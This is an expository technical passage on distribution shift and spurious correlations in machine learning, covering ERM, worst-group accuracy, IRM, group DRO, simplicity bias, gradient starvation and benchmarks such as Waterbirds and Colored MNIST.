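# Learning diverse representations for fast adaptation to distribution shift

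## Supervised learning, the i.i.d. assumption and distribution shift

Classifiers often do well on data that resemble their training data and badly once the data change. A classifier trained in the ordinary way tends to rely on whichever pattern predicts the label most easily, and that pattern may not hold elsewhere. Learning diverse representations for fast adaptation to distribution shift addresses this by training several predictors that rely on different patterns, then using a small amount of data from the new setting to find or combine the ones that still work. The phrase comes from Pace, Russo and Shanahan's 2020 paper of the same name, and other research groups have developed their own versions.

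### Risk and empirical risk

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples, each consisting of an input $x$ (a photograph, say) and a label $y$ ("cow"), and has to find a function $f$ that predicts the label of inputs outside that collection. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse mistakes. The quantity one would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the distribution $p$ that supplies inputs and labels:

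$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, since it would take the whole distribution. What one has is $n$ labelled examples, and their average loss is the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model's parameters to minimise this average. It is the standard way to train a classifier and the baseline for every method discussed here.

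The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, connects the two formulas. For any predictor fixed in advance, the empirical risk is then an unbiased estimate of the risk, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. ERM instead fits the predictor to the same examples that go into the average, so the training loss tends to underestimate the risk, and practitioners hold back some examples as a test set. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a large test set gives a precise estimate of accuracy. For example, with 10,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

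*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes that ERM has strong theoretical foundations for i.i.d. data but can fail dramatically when test conditions differ. A held-out test set can't reveal this problem because it comes from the same pool as the training set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers often create this similarity between training and test data themselves. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular data set derived from NIST, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes, which discarded information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

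A thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues has become the stock example of the field. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is a core cue, a feature whose relation to the label survives the shift, while the background is a spurious cue because its relation to the label changes. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, even if it is real in the training data and not a measurement error. The term therefore always presupposes some particular change.

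### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the source distribution, which supplies the labelled training data, and the target distribution, on which the model has to work. One can sort shifts by the part of the joint distribution that moves:

- The inputs change, but the label that goes with a given input does not. The new photographs are darker, for instance.
- The labels change in frequency, but each class looks as it did. The new region has nine cows to every camel.
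- The relation between a cue and the label changes. Grass used to mean "cow" 95% of the time and now means it half the time.

The shifts that matter most here are changes in the relation between cue and label. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, distinguish them from other shifts by writing $p(y) = \sum_a p(y\mid a)\,p(a)$, where $a$ is a nuisance attribute such as the background. Spurious correlation concerns $p(y\mid a)$, while backgrounds that are rare in training (low-data drift) or missing from it (unseen data shift) concern $p(a)$. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use a toy model in which only the relation between cue and label changes. The attribute agrees with the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing, and the distribution of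 the features given both label and attribute stays the same.

If the animal is clearly visible in every photograph, the correct label for a given set of pixels never changes, so a move from pasture to beach is formally a change in the inputs. The move also changes how well the background alone predicts the label. A predictor that is right on both distributions therefore exists, but the source data do not guarantee that ERM will select it over the alternatives, a situation known as underspecification.

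### Representations, heads and probes

A neural network classifier has two parts. The first, $h$, turns the photograph into a vector of numbers called the representation, usually taken from the last hidden layer. The second, the head $c$, is a classifier that turns this vector into a label, so that $f(x) = c(h(x))$. The head is much smaller than $h$. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists 23.5 million parameters for ResNet-50, a common image network. Its representation has 2,048 entries, so a linear head that separates cows from camels needs only 2,048 weights and an intercept.

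Suppose the representation has two entries. The first is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and the second is $+1$ for a cow's body and $-1$ for a camel's. The head computes $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$ and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive. ERM on the source data might produce the weights $(3, 1)$, which classify every ordinary photograph correctly. For the cow on the beach, the sum is $-3 + 1 = -2$, so the head outputs "camel".

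The representation is fine in this case, so one can freeze it (hold the weights of $h$ fixed) and train a new linear classifier on it, called a linear probe, using a few photographs in which the background no longer helps. Weights near $(0, 1)$ then fit best, and the probe classifies the cow on the beach correctly. The probe has so few parameters that it needs few examples, which makes adaptation fast. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes retraining the head on a small set in which all combinations of label and background are equally common.

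A probe can fail because the network never computed the second entry, in which case no head can recover it. It can also fail as the original head did, if its training examples contain the same spurious correlation. Holstege and colleagues fitted probes on such data and found that they favoured the directions in which the representation varied most. Rescaling the representation so that all directions varied equally raised accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs by 13.5 percentage points, without any new labels.

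### The recurring data sets

The same few benchmarks recur in this literature. The percentages below for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are based on the training-set counts that LaBonte and colleagues published.

| Data set | Label | Spurious cue | Link in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Automobile or truck | Handwritten digit, 0 or 1 | Complete: the digit predicts every label |
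| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 85.2% of birds on water are waterbirds; 98.4% of birds on land are landbirds |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | 24.2% of women are blond, 2.0% of men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | 76.1% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, 30.0% of pairs without |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in a tissue image | Features specific to a hospital | No designed link; classes balanced; test hospital absent from training |

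Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) created the MNIST-CIFAR dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to study simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive cue. Each image places a digit and a photograph one above the other, always pairing a zero with an automobile and a one with a truck. Either half is enough to classify the image, so treating the digit as the spurious cue is a convention. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) follows this convention by taking its labels from the photographs. The spurious correlation is complete because the two cues agree in every labelled training example.

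Waterbirds is also artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their photographs and pasted 95% of each kind in the training set onto the matching background. Waterbirds make up only 85.2% of the training birds on water, as the table shows, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. The 5% of landbirds on water come to 184 images, compared with 1,057 of waterbirds. In the test set, half of each kind appears on each background, so waterbirds make up 22.4% of the birds on either one, and the background no longer helps predict the kind of bird.

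In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, being male is strong evidence against blond hair, but being female is only weak evidence about hair color, since three quarters of the women are not blond either. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are a spurious cue for contradiction because crowdworkers often used them when writing contradictory sentences.

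*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes subpopulation shift, where the test data contain familiar groups in new proportions, from domain generalisation, where the test data come from sources absent from training. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI fit the description of subpopulation shift, whereas Camelyon17 is a domain generalisation problem. Its training set has 302,436 image patches from three hospitals and its test set has 85,054 from another, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Nobody added an artificial cue to the data, but hospitals differ in equipment and in how they stain tissue. An ERM model scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new one. That comparison doesn't control for how difficult the new hospital's slides are, so the shift may not account for the whole drop.

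### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides most of what goes wrong on these data sets. Suppose a model gets 98% right on the 95% of examples where the background matches the animal, and 30% right on the rest. Its average accuracy is $0.95 \times 98 + 0.05 \times 30 = 94.6\%$. If the two kinds of example become equally common, its average falls to 64%.

The usual remedy is to divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious cue, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the model above, that is 30%. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst-group accuracy when a shift changes only the groups' proportions. This bound doesn't cover a new hospital, where the examples within each group may also differ.

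The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be large in practice. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM models to convergence and obtained average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. The models were almost perfect on the training data in every group, but they generalized poorly to new examples from the worst groups.

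A breakdown by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, shows where the average comes from. Their ERM model on Waterbirds got 99.3% of landbirds on land right, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The last group makes up 1.2% of the training set, and the average uses training-set proportions as its weights, so a model that got every one of those birds wrong could still average close to 99%. (The worst-group figure is 72.6% here and 60.0% above largely because Liu and colleagues tuned their model for the worst group. "The ERM baseline" is not one fixed number.)

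The measure is also imprecise, because the worst group is usually small. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, and at an accuracy near 41% the standard error is almost four percentage points. A difference of two or three points between methods on a single run is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Methods that use extra information

Several well-known methods attack spurious correlations by asking for more than a pile of labelled examples.

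Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses training data sorted into several environments, such as photographs from different countries, to learn a representation for which the same head is optimal in every environment. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the best way to use grass as a cue differs between the two, so IRM favours a representation that discards it.

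Sagawa and colleagues' version of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss, instead of the overall average, and needs a group label on every training example. With default settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting every training example, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

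Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model for a limited time, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. Liu and colleagues report 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after tuning JTT on a validation set with group labels, but 62.5% after tuning it for average accuracy.

Each method needs source data with some trace of the distinction it is meant to learn, and a complete spurious correlation leaves none. The group "cow on sand" is empty, so group DRO has no loss to compute for it, the first JTT model makes no informative mistakes, and the correlation is perfect in every environment given to IRM. Even when environments do differ, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear head can miss the invariant predictor in some settings, however many environments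 it receives. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues measured 64.2% for IRM and 68.4% for group DRO, against 70.3% for ERM. The scores varied by six to eight points between runs, so these results are not evidence that the methods either help or hurt.

### What "diversity" can refer to

Without environments or group labels, one option is to train several different predictors. This requires a definition of "different", which older research on ensembles (sets of classifiers that vote) never settled. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) found no generally accepted formal definition, compared ten statistics in use, and doubted that such measures help much in building real ensembles. In one of their examples, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong. A measure based on the entropy of the votes gives the maximum score, and the majority is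 always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the score stays at the maximum but the majority is always wrong. All ten statistics measure diversity of errors, which suits cows and camels badly because a grass detector and a cow detector that both classify every source photograph correctly make no errors to compare. Researchers studying distribution shift have therefore looked for diversity elsewhere. One option is to look for it in the predictions on unlabelled photographs where the cues conflict, such as the cow on the beach. Pace and colleagues look for it in the representations, which should carry as little information about one another as possible once the label is known. IRM relies on diverse training environments, and that diversity comes from whoever collected the data.

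## Why ordinary training relies on spurious correlations

All of these approaches assume that ERM tends to produce a grass detector. This can happen in two ways. Sometimes grass predicts the label better than the animal's shape does on the source data, so minimising the average loss should produce a grass detector. In other cases the shape predicts the label at least as well, but something about the training procedure makes a grass detector the more likely result. The distinction matters because a search among predictors that fit the source data well can find a cow detector only if the cow detector is one of them.

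### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers use "spurious" loosely. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, start from the textbook sense, a correlation without a causal relation, and find three narrower definitions in research on language processing. Under one, a correlation is spurious if there is no good reason for it, as when the words "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with contradictions in SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. Under another, it is spurious if it does not carry over to new contexts. The strictest, which they take from Gardner and colleagues, covers every correlation between a single word and a label, on the grounds that negation or sarcasm can reverse the meaning of any word.

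These definitions disagree even about easy cases. "Amazing" is a sign of a positive review, but a model that relies on it can misjudge "not amazing". Even the strictest definition misses some spurious correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky imagine a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then misjudge "not very good". One could also balance pairs and longer combinations, but a data set balanced for every combination would leave a model nothing to learn.

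Work on distribution shift needs a definition relative to a shift, like that of Arjovsky and colleagues. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, make this precise by splitting the input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$ such that

$$p_{\text{source}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{target}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{source}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{target}}(x^s \mid y)$$

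The same cue can be core for one shift and spurious for another, regardless of whether it is a cause of the label or a good reason for predicting it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that a bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore background texture, whereas colour or texture may be the sensible choice for traffic signs and medical images. The same is true of facts. When Schwartz and Stanovsky were writing, "Joe Biden" was a good default answer to the question of who is president of the United States, but it was wrong for a question about 2019.

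The definition oddly counts a cue as spurious even if the shift makes it more reliable. More importantly, the definition compares two distributions, so nobody can apply it to the source data alone.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with IRM, has become the standard example of a shortcut (a spurious cue that a model can use in place of the core one) that predicts the label better than the core cue does on the source data. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how it is constructed. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a model that reads every digit correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label (including the wrong ones) with probability 0.9 in one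 training environment, 0.8 in another and 0.1 in the test environment. ERM pools the two training environments, so if they are equally large, the colour matches the label 85% of the time in its training data.

The best classifier for these data follows from Bayes' rule. Once the label is known, the digit and the colour are independent, so their log-odds add up. Let $d$ be $+1$ if the digit is 5–9 and $-1$ otherwise, and let $c$ be $+1$ for the colour that usually goes with the label "5–9" and $-1$ for the other. With equally common classes,

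$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid d,c)}{P(y=-1\mid d,c)} = d\,\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} + c\,\log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.10\,d + 1.73\,c$$

The colour's term is always the larger one, so the sign of the sum is always the sign of $c$.

| Digit and colour | Share of source images | Odds in favour of the colour's label | Probability that the colour is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 67.5% | 5.67 × 3 = 17 | 94.4% |
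| Conflict | 32.5% | 5.67 / 3 = 1.89 | 65.4% |

When the digit and the colour indicate different labels, the most accurate classifier on the source data always predicts the label indicated by the colour. It therefore gives the same answers as a classifier that uses only the colour, and both are right 85% of the time.

The digit still improves the probabilities. Log loss (also called cross-entropy) is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label, so giving each of two labels a probability of 50% scores 1 bit. The best classifier that uses only the colour has a log loss of about 0.61 bits, and the best one that uses both cues has about 0.51. Learning the digit therefore lowers the training loss, although it changes only the network's confidence and not the label it predicts.

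In the test environment, this ideal source classifier is right 10% of the time and has a log loss of about 2 bits, both worse than tossing a coin. A classifier that used only the digit would be right 75% of the time. More source data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact source distribution.

Real networks rely mostly, but not entirely, on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ERM network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and measured 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in testing. No rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% on the training distribution, so the network must have memorised some individual images. Its test accuracy is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so the digit did override the colour on some images. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% in testing, and IRM reached 67.1%.

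The same paper proposes spectral decoupling, a method that penalises large outputs. It reached 68.4% accuracy in testing without any environment labels. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because the method changes the objective, and its training accuracy was only 70.0%, fifteen points below what the colour alone would give. The pooled source data gives no reason to accept that lower accuracy. The researchers tuned every method with access to the test environment, and they present the result only as evidence that the penalty can influence which features a network learns.

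*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls failures of this kind structural. In one of its examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the best predictor for those data has to use the ink. In such cases, a method that looks for different predictors has to accept some loss of source accuracy (ten percentage points on Colored MNIST) to find one that doesn't rely on the spurious feature.

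### When both cues fit equally well

In many perception tasks there is no such conflict, because the core cue alone determines the label. D'Amour and colleagues describe this situation with the set of near-optimal predictors. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that a given network can compute and $R_S$ the risk on the source distribution. With an explicit tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set is

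$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_S(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_S(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This is a problem only if they behave differently on the target distribution, in which case evaluating them on a held-out source test set won't distinguish them.

Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the share of the model class, by volume, taken up by the largest subset whose members all have low training and validation risk and almost always disagree with one another on shifted data. Taken literally, this share is always zero when there are two classes, because at least two of any three predictors must give the same answer to a given input, so the subset can have at most two members. In practice, Teney and colleagues use the number of distinct models they manage to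 train as their indicator.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training a ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a different random seed each time. The seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would cope best with pixelation. Some shifts produced much less variation between networks. Changing the brightness, for example, gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

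A bigger model pre-trained on more data, about 300 million images, had the same problem. Researchers fine-tuned it on ImageNet thirty times. Average accuracy rose to 86.2% on ordinary images and to 46.2% on images with altered contrast, where ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.1%. But accuracy still varied more between runs on the altered images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

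Their experiment with BERT, a language model, examined reliance on gender stereotypes. They pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. They then tested whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". Across many professions, the correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. Models with similar test scores therefore differed a great deal in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

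### Simplicity bias

Underspecification explains why ERM might return a grass detector, but if ERM chose arbitrarily from $\mathcal{F}^*$, it should also return a cow detector fairly often. Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice is far from arbitrary.

Besides MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues built synthetic data sets with cues whose simplicity they could measure exactly. They define a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to classify examples as accurately as the cue allows. In a "linear" cue, all positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" cue, the two classes alternate in five separate bands, so a classifier needs a boundary with four linear pieces. One of the data sets has 50 cues, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each cue alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

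To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them, replacing their values with values from randomly chosen examples. They then measured how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This ranking score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the linear cue, but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all 49 slab cues at once. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a network given 249 slab cues and one linear cue still used only the linear one. The networks were able to learn the slab cues, since accuracy was again 100% when the researchers removed the linear cue and kept the same number of training examples.

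On MNIST-CIFAR, where each image combines a digit with a photograph, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Scrambling the photographs did not affect their accuracy, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue the worse predictor. They made the linear cue uninformative for 10% of the examples, which capped its accuracy at 95%, and combined it with 7-slab cues that still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the linear cue alone. They scored 94–95% on test data and 98–100% on training data, so they had apparently memorised the remaining training examples instead of learning the slabs. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. The training procedure failed to find slab-based predictors even though they have a clearly lower source risk, so this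 failure is not, strictly speaking, due to underspecification.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a much simpler model. The network has one hidden layer, training adjusts only the first layer's weights, and the data consist of a linear cue, a 3-slab cue and $d-2$ coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the slab cue by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define features rigorously and establish the bias more thoroughly, again for one hidden layer. For deep networks the evidence is experimental, and the extreme form of the bias comes from data sets designed to bring it out. A handwritten 0 or 1 is much easier to recognise than a truck, while the difference in difficulty between recognising a cow and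 recognising its pasture may be smaller. Shah and colleagues call the extension to other data a conjecture.

### Gradient starvation

It is still unclear why a network doesn't learn the second cue once it has mastered the first. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, let the margin $m = y f(x)$ be the network's output multiplied by the label, which is positive when the network is right. The loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of its slope is $1/(1+e^m)$. The slope is 0.5 at $m=0$ and 0.0067 at $m=5$. Once the grass alone has brought a photograph's margin to 5, that photograph has about 1/75 of the influence it had at $m=0$ on every weight in the network, including those that might have come to detect the cow.

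A small linear model shows the effect on the finished classifier. Suppose that grass and body shape both match the label in every training photograph, but the grass signal is three times as strong:

$$f(x) = 3\,w_1 g + w_2 b, \qquad g = b = y$$

Every gradient step then changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. If both start at zero, $w_1 = 3w_2$ throughout training, so the grass contributes $3w_1 = 9w_2$ to the margin and the shape contributes $w_2$. When the margin reaches 5, the grass accounts for 4.5 of it and the shape for 0.5. Without the grass, the shape would contribute all 5 at the same margin. For a cow on a beach, the output is $-4.5 + 0.5 = -4$, so the model confidently predicts "camel".

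The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features starve the gradient for rarer ones and so slow down their learning. Pezeshki and colleagues give a general definition. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{\partial z_j^*}{\partial (s_i^2)} < 0$$

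When two features are coupled, strengthening the stronger one makes the network less responsive to the weaker one. The proof of this result assumes two classes, only two features, and a network so wide that it behaves like a linear function of its parameters. The features in the proof are mathematical directions computed from the network and the training data, and they need not correspond to anything like grass or body shape.

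The team's experiments go beyond these assumptions. In one, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the team shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this, but spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. Its penalty on large outputs keeps margins from growing, so examples the network already classifies correctly continue to influence the weights.

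On CelebA, a variant of spectral decoupling with four tuned hyperparameters raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 40.4% to 83.2% without group labels. The data therefore don't make ERM's poor result inevitable, though the experiment can't show that gradient starvation was the only cause.

A complete spurious correlation is harder to deal with. In the linear model above, any loss that depends only on the outputs for the training photographs, including spectral decoupling, still moves the two weights in a three-to-one ratio. Changing the penalty only changes how far they move.

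### Shortcuts that have exceptions

Most real shortcuts are imperfect. If a few cows in the training set stand on sand, shape predicts the label better than background does, but ERM often still relies on the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur studied why. As Barsbey and colleagues summarise their work, two properties of the training data, called geometric and statistical skews, can lead a maximum-margin classifier to use spurious features even in such cases. A maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It is relevant because, as Shah and colleagues note, earlier work had proved that gradient descent leads linear networks to this solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

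Extending the linear model shows how a preference for small weights might have this effect. The grass signal still has strength 3 and the shape signal strength 1, but each photograph now also has a unique pattern of strength 10, which the classifier can use to memorise it. The training set contains 1,000 ordinary photographs and 10 in which the background is the wrong one for the animal. A classifier with a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on everything else meets all the requirements, and its squared weights add up to 1. The maximum-margin solution reduces this sum to 0.33 by putting a weight of 0.22 on grass and 0.33 on shape and memorising the exceptions. It classifies all the training photographs correctly, but its output for a new photograph of a cow on a beach is about $-0.31$, so it misclassifies the cow as a camel.

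With 100 exceptions, there are too many to memorise efficiently. The weights become 0.06 on grass and 0.79 on shape, and the new cow gets an output of $+0.62$. The switch happens at about 22 exceptions per 1,000 ordinary photographs. The exact number depends on the strengths chosen, but the example shows how a classifier can rely on a shortcut even after seeing and correctly classifying examples that contradict it.

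### Why a new random seed rarely changes the cue

Even if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains both grass detectors and cow detectors, training several networks with different seeds may not produce one of each, because the seed doesn't change which cue is simpler or stronger. In the linear model with two perfect cues, if the initial weights lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the shape contributes between 0.38 and 0.62 to a margin of 5 after training, and every resulting classifier misclassifies the cow on the beach as a camel.

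Shah and colleagues found much the same in real networks. On their data sets, ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest cue, although averaging the predictions helped somewhat. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all shared this bias. Essentially the same small change, applied to every input, made each of them misclassify most examples.

The fifty ResNets did differ by seed, plausibly because ordinary training images hardly constrain how a network handles heavy pixelation and no single easy cue dominates there, so small random differences in training can decide the outcome. The BERT results are consistent with this explanation. The models varied in how strongly they relied on gender, but the correlation was at least 0.3 in all 100 runs, so no seed produced a model free of the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues say that varying the seed explores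 $\mathcal{F}^*$ only partially, and Teney and colleagues report that different initialisations are not always enough to produce significantly different models. The methods in the coming sections therefore add an explicit term to the training objective that rewards difference.

### The effect of the learning rate

The strength of gradient descent's simplicity bias depends on the training settings. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and otherwise trained most of their networks the same way until the networks classified every training example correctly. They then measured accuracy on test data in which the spurious cue was unrelated to the label. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the rate at which training became unstable.

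| Data set | Network | Lowest accuracy across learning rates | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST (bright and dim digit side by side) | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

In this version of Colored MNIST, unlike the one with noisy labels, the digit always predicts the label. The colour conflicts with the label in 2.5% of the training images, so a network that fits the data perfectly can use both the colour (the shortcut) and the digit (the core cue). The learning rate affects which member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ training returns. Its effect was greater for the larger networks on Colored MNIST and only modest on CelebA.

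Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that is also based on cross-entropy. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut, so it correctly classifies the images where the cues agree and misclassifies the few where they conflict. Large learning rates make its outputs grow quickly. The loss on a correct prediction then shrinks exponentially, while the loss on a wrong one keeps growing. If the network is equally confident about all images, the 2.5% that conflict account for about 30% of the total loss at a margin of 2 and about 98% at a margin of 6. Large learning rates therefore have an effect similar to repeating the conflicting images many times, as JTT does deliberately.

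The formal result behind this assumes two classes and a network that follows the shortcut on every example, and it describes what happens as the outputs grow without limit. It doesn't prove that large learning rates lead to robust networks. The evidence connecting it to real training is a strong correlation between a network's test accuracy and the largest share of the loss that conflicting images reached during training. By the authors' own account, the explanation is far from complete. The mechanism also needs conflicting images, so it can't help when the spurious correlation is complete.

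Tuning the learning rate alone could change accuracy by as much as 50 points, so almost any new method can look good against an ERM baseline with a badly chosen learning rate.

### When a spurious correlation is removable at all

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study what any algorithm could achieve with data sorted into environments. Their statistical theory assumes a linear model with Gaussian variables. Of the $d$ input dimensions, $k$ carry the core cue and the other $d-k$ carry spurious cues. The relation between the spurious cues and the label can vary between environments, and $\gamma$ measures how much it varies.

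If the relation is the same in every environment, all environments have the same distribution, and no amount of data can identify the core dimensions. Training on a single source distribution is the special case with one environment. If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the differences between environments thus quadruples the amount of data required. The formula also assumes that the environments vary every spurious direction, which takes at least $d-k+1$ of them. With 20 dimensions and 4 core ones, that means 17 environments.

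Training may miss the core cue even when there is enough data to identify it. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the core cue from a manageable number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve another problem that they assume to be intractable. The result concerns specially constructed worst cases and depends on this assumption, which they don't derive from better-known conjectures. On synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

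They also ran experiments on a version of Colored MNIST. As a stand-in for $\gamma$, they used the difference between environments in how often the colour contradicts the label. With a difference of 0.4 and only 500 training images, IRM reached 72.0% accuracy on shifted test data, and a network trained on greyscale images reached 82.0%. With 2,000 images the gap almost closed, at 91.0% and 93.0%. Accuracies above 75% would be impossible if the test labels contained the usual 25% noise, so these figures aren't comparable with the 23.7% reported earlier. The next table shows the results for 2,000 images as the difference between environments varies.

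| Difference between environments | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, average | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 54.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.8 | 92.0% | 76.0% | 94.5% | 84.0% |

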